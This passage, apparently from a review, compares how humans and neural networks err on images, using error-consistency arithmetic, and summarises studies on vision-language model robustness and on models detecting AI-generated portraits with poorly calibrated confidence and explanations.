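Here $p_o$ is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracy. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that the value for a person paired with even the best network was only about half the value for two people. Li and colleagues found no sign that newer models were more like people in this respect. Networks of very different designs, however, tend to fail on the same pictures.

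Because of this difference, a person makes a better check on a network than a second network would, as long as the person has time to look. If two observers each have an error rate $e$, the formula implies that both are wrong on a share $e^2 + \kappa e(1-e)$ of the pictures. With an error rate of 10%, that is 46 pictures in 1,000 when $\kappa$ is 0.4 and 28 when it is 0.2.

Newer models have also caught up with people on some tasks without becoming as dependable. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) found that leading models that read pictures and text, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much less robust than people at comparing images. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that two small open models were 36% and 30% accurate on one set of pictures that contradict common sense, though both models are too old to show what the best models can do now.

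A more recent study, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), compared 19 models with 1,667 adults. In June 2026, no model beat adults in their twenties and thirties, but in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did. However, when the researchers changed the four practice pictures given to the models, about a quarter of the verdicts on individual portraits changed. The models' confidence gave little indication of whether they were right, and the clues they cited matched their verdicts more closely than they matched the truth. Someone who used such a model to screen portraits would get better answers than from a typical young adult, but couldn't rely on its confidence or explanations to decide which answers to check.
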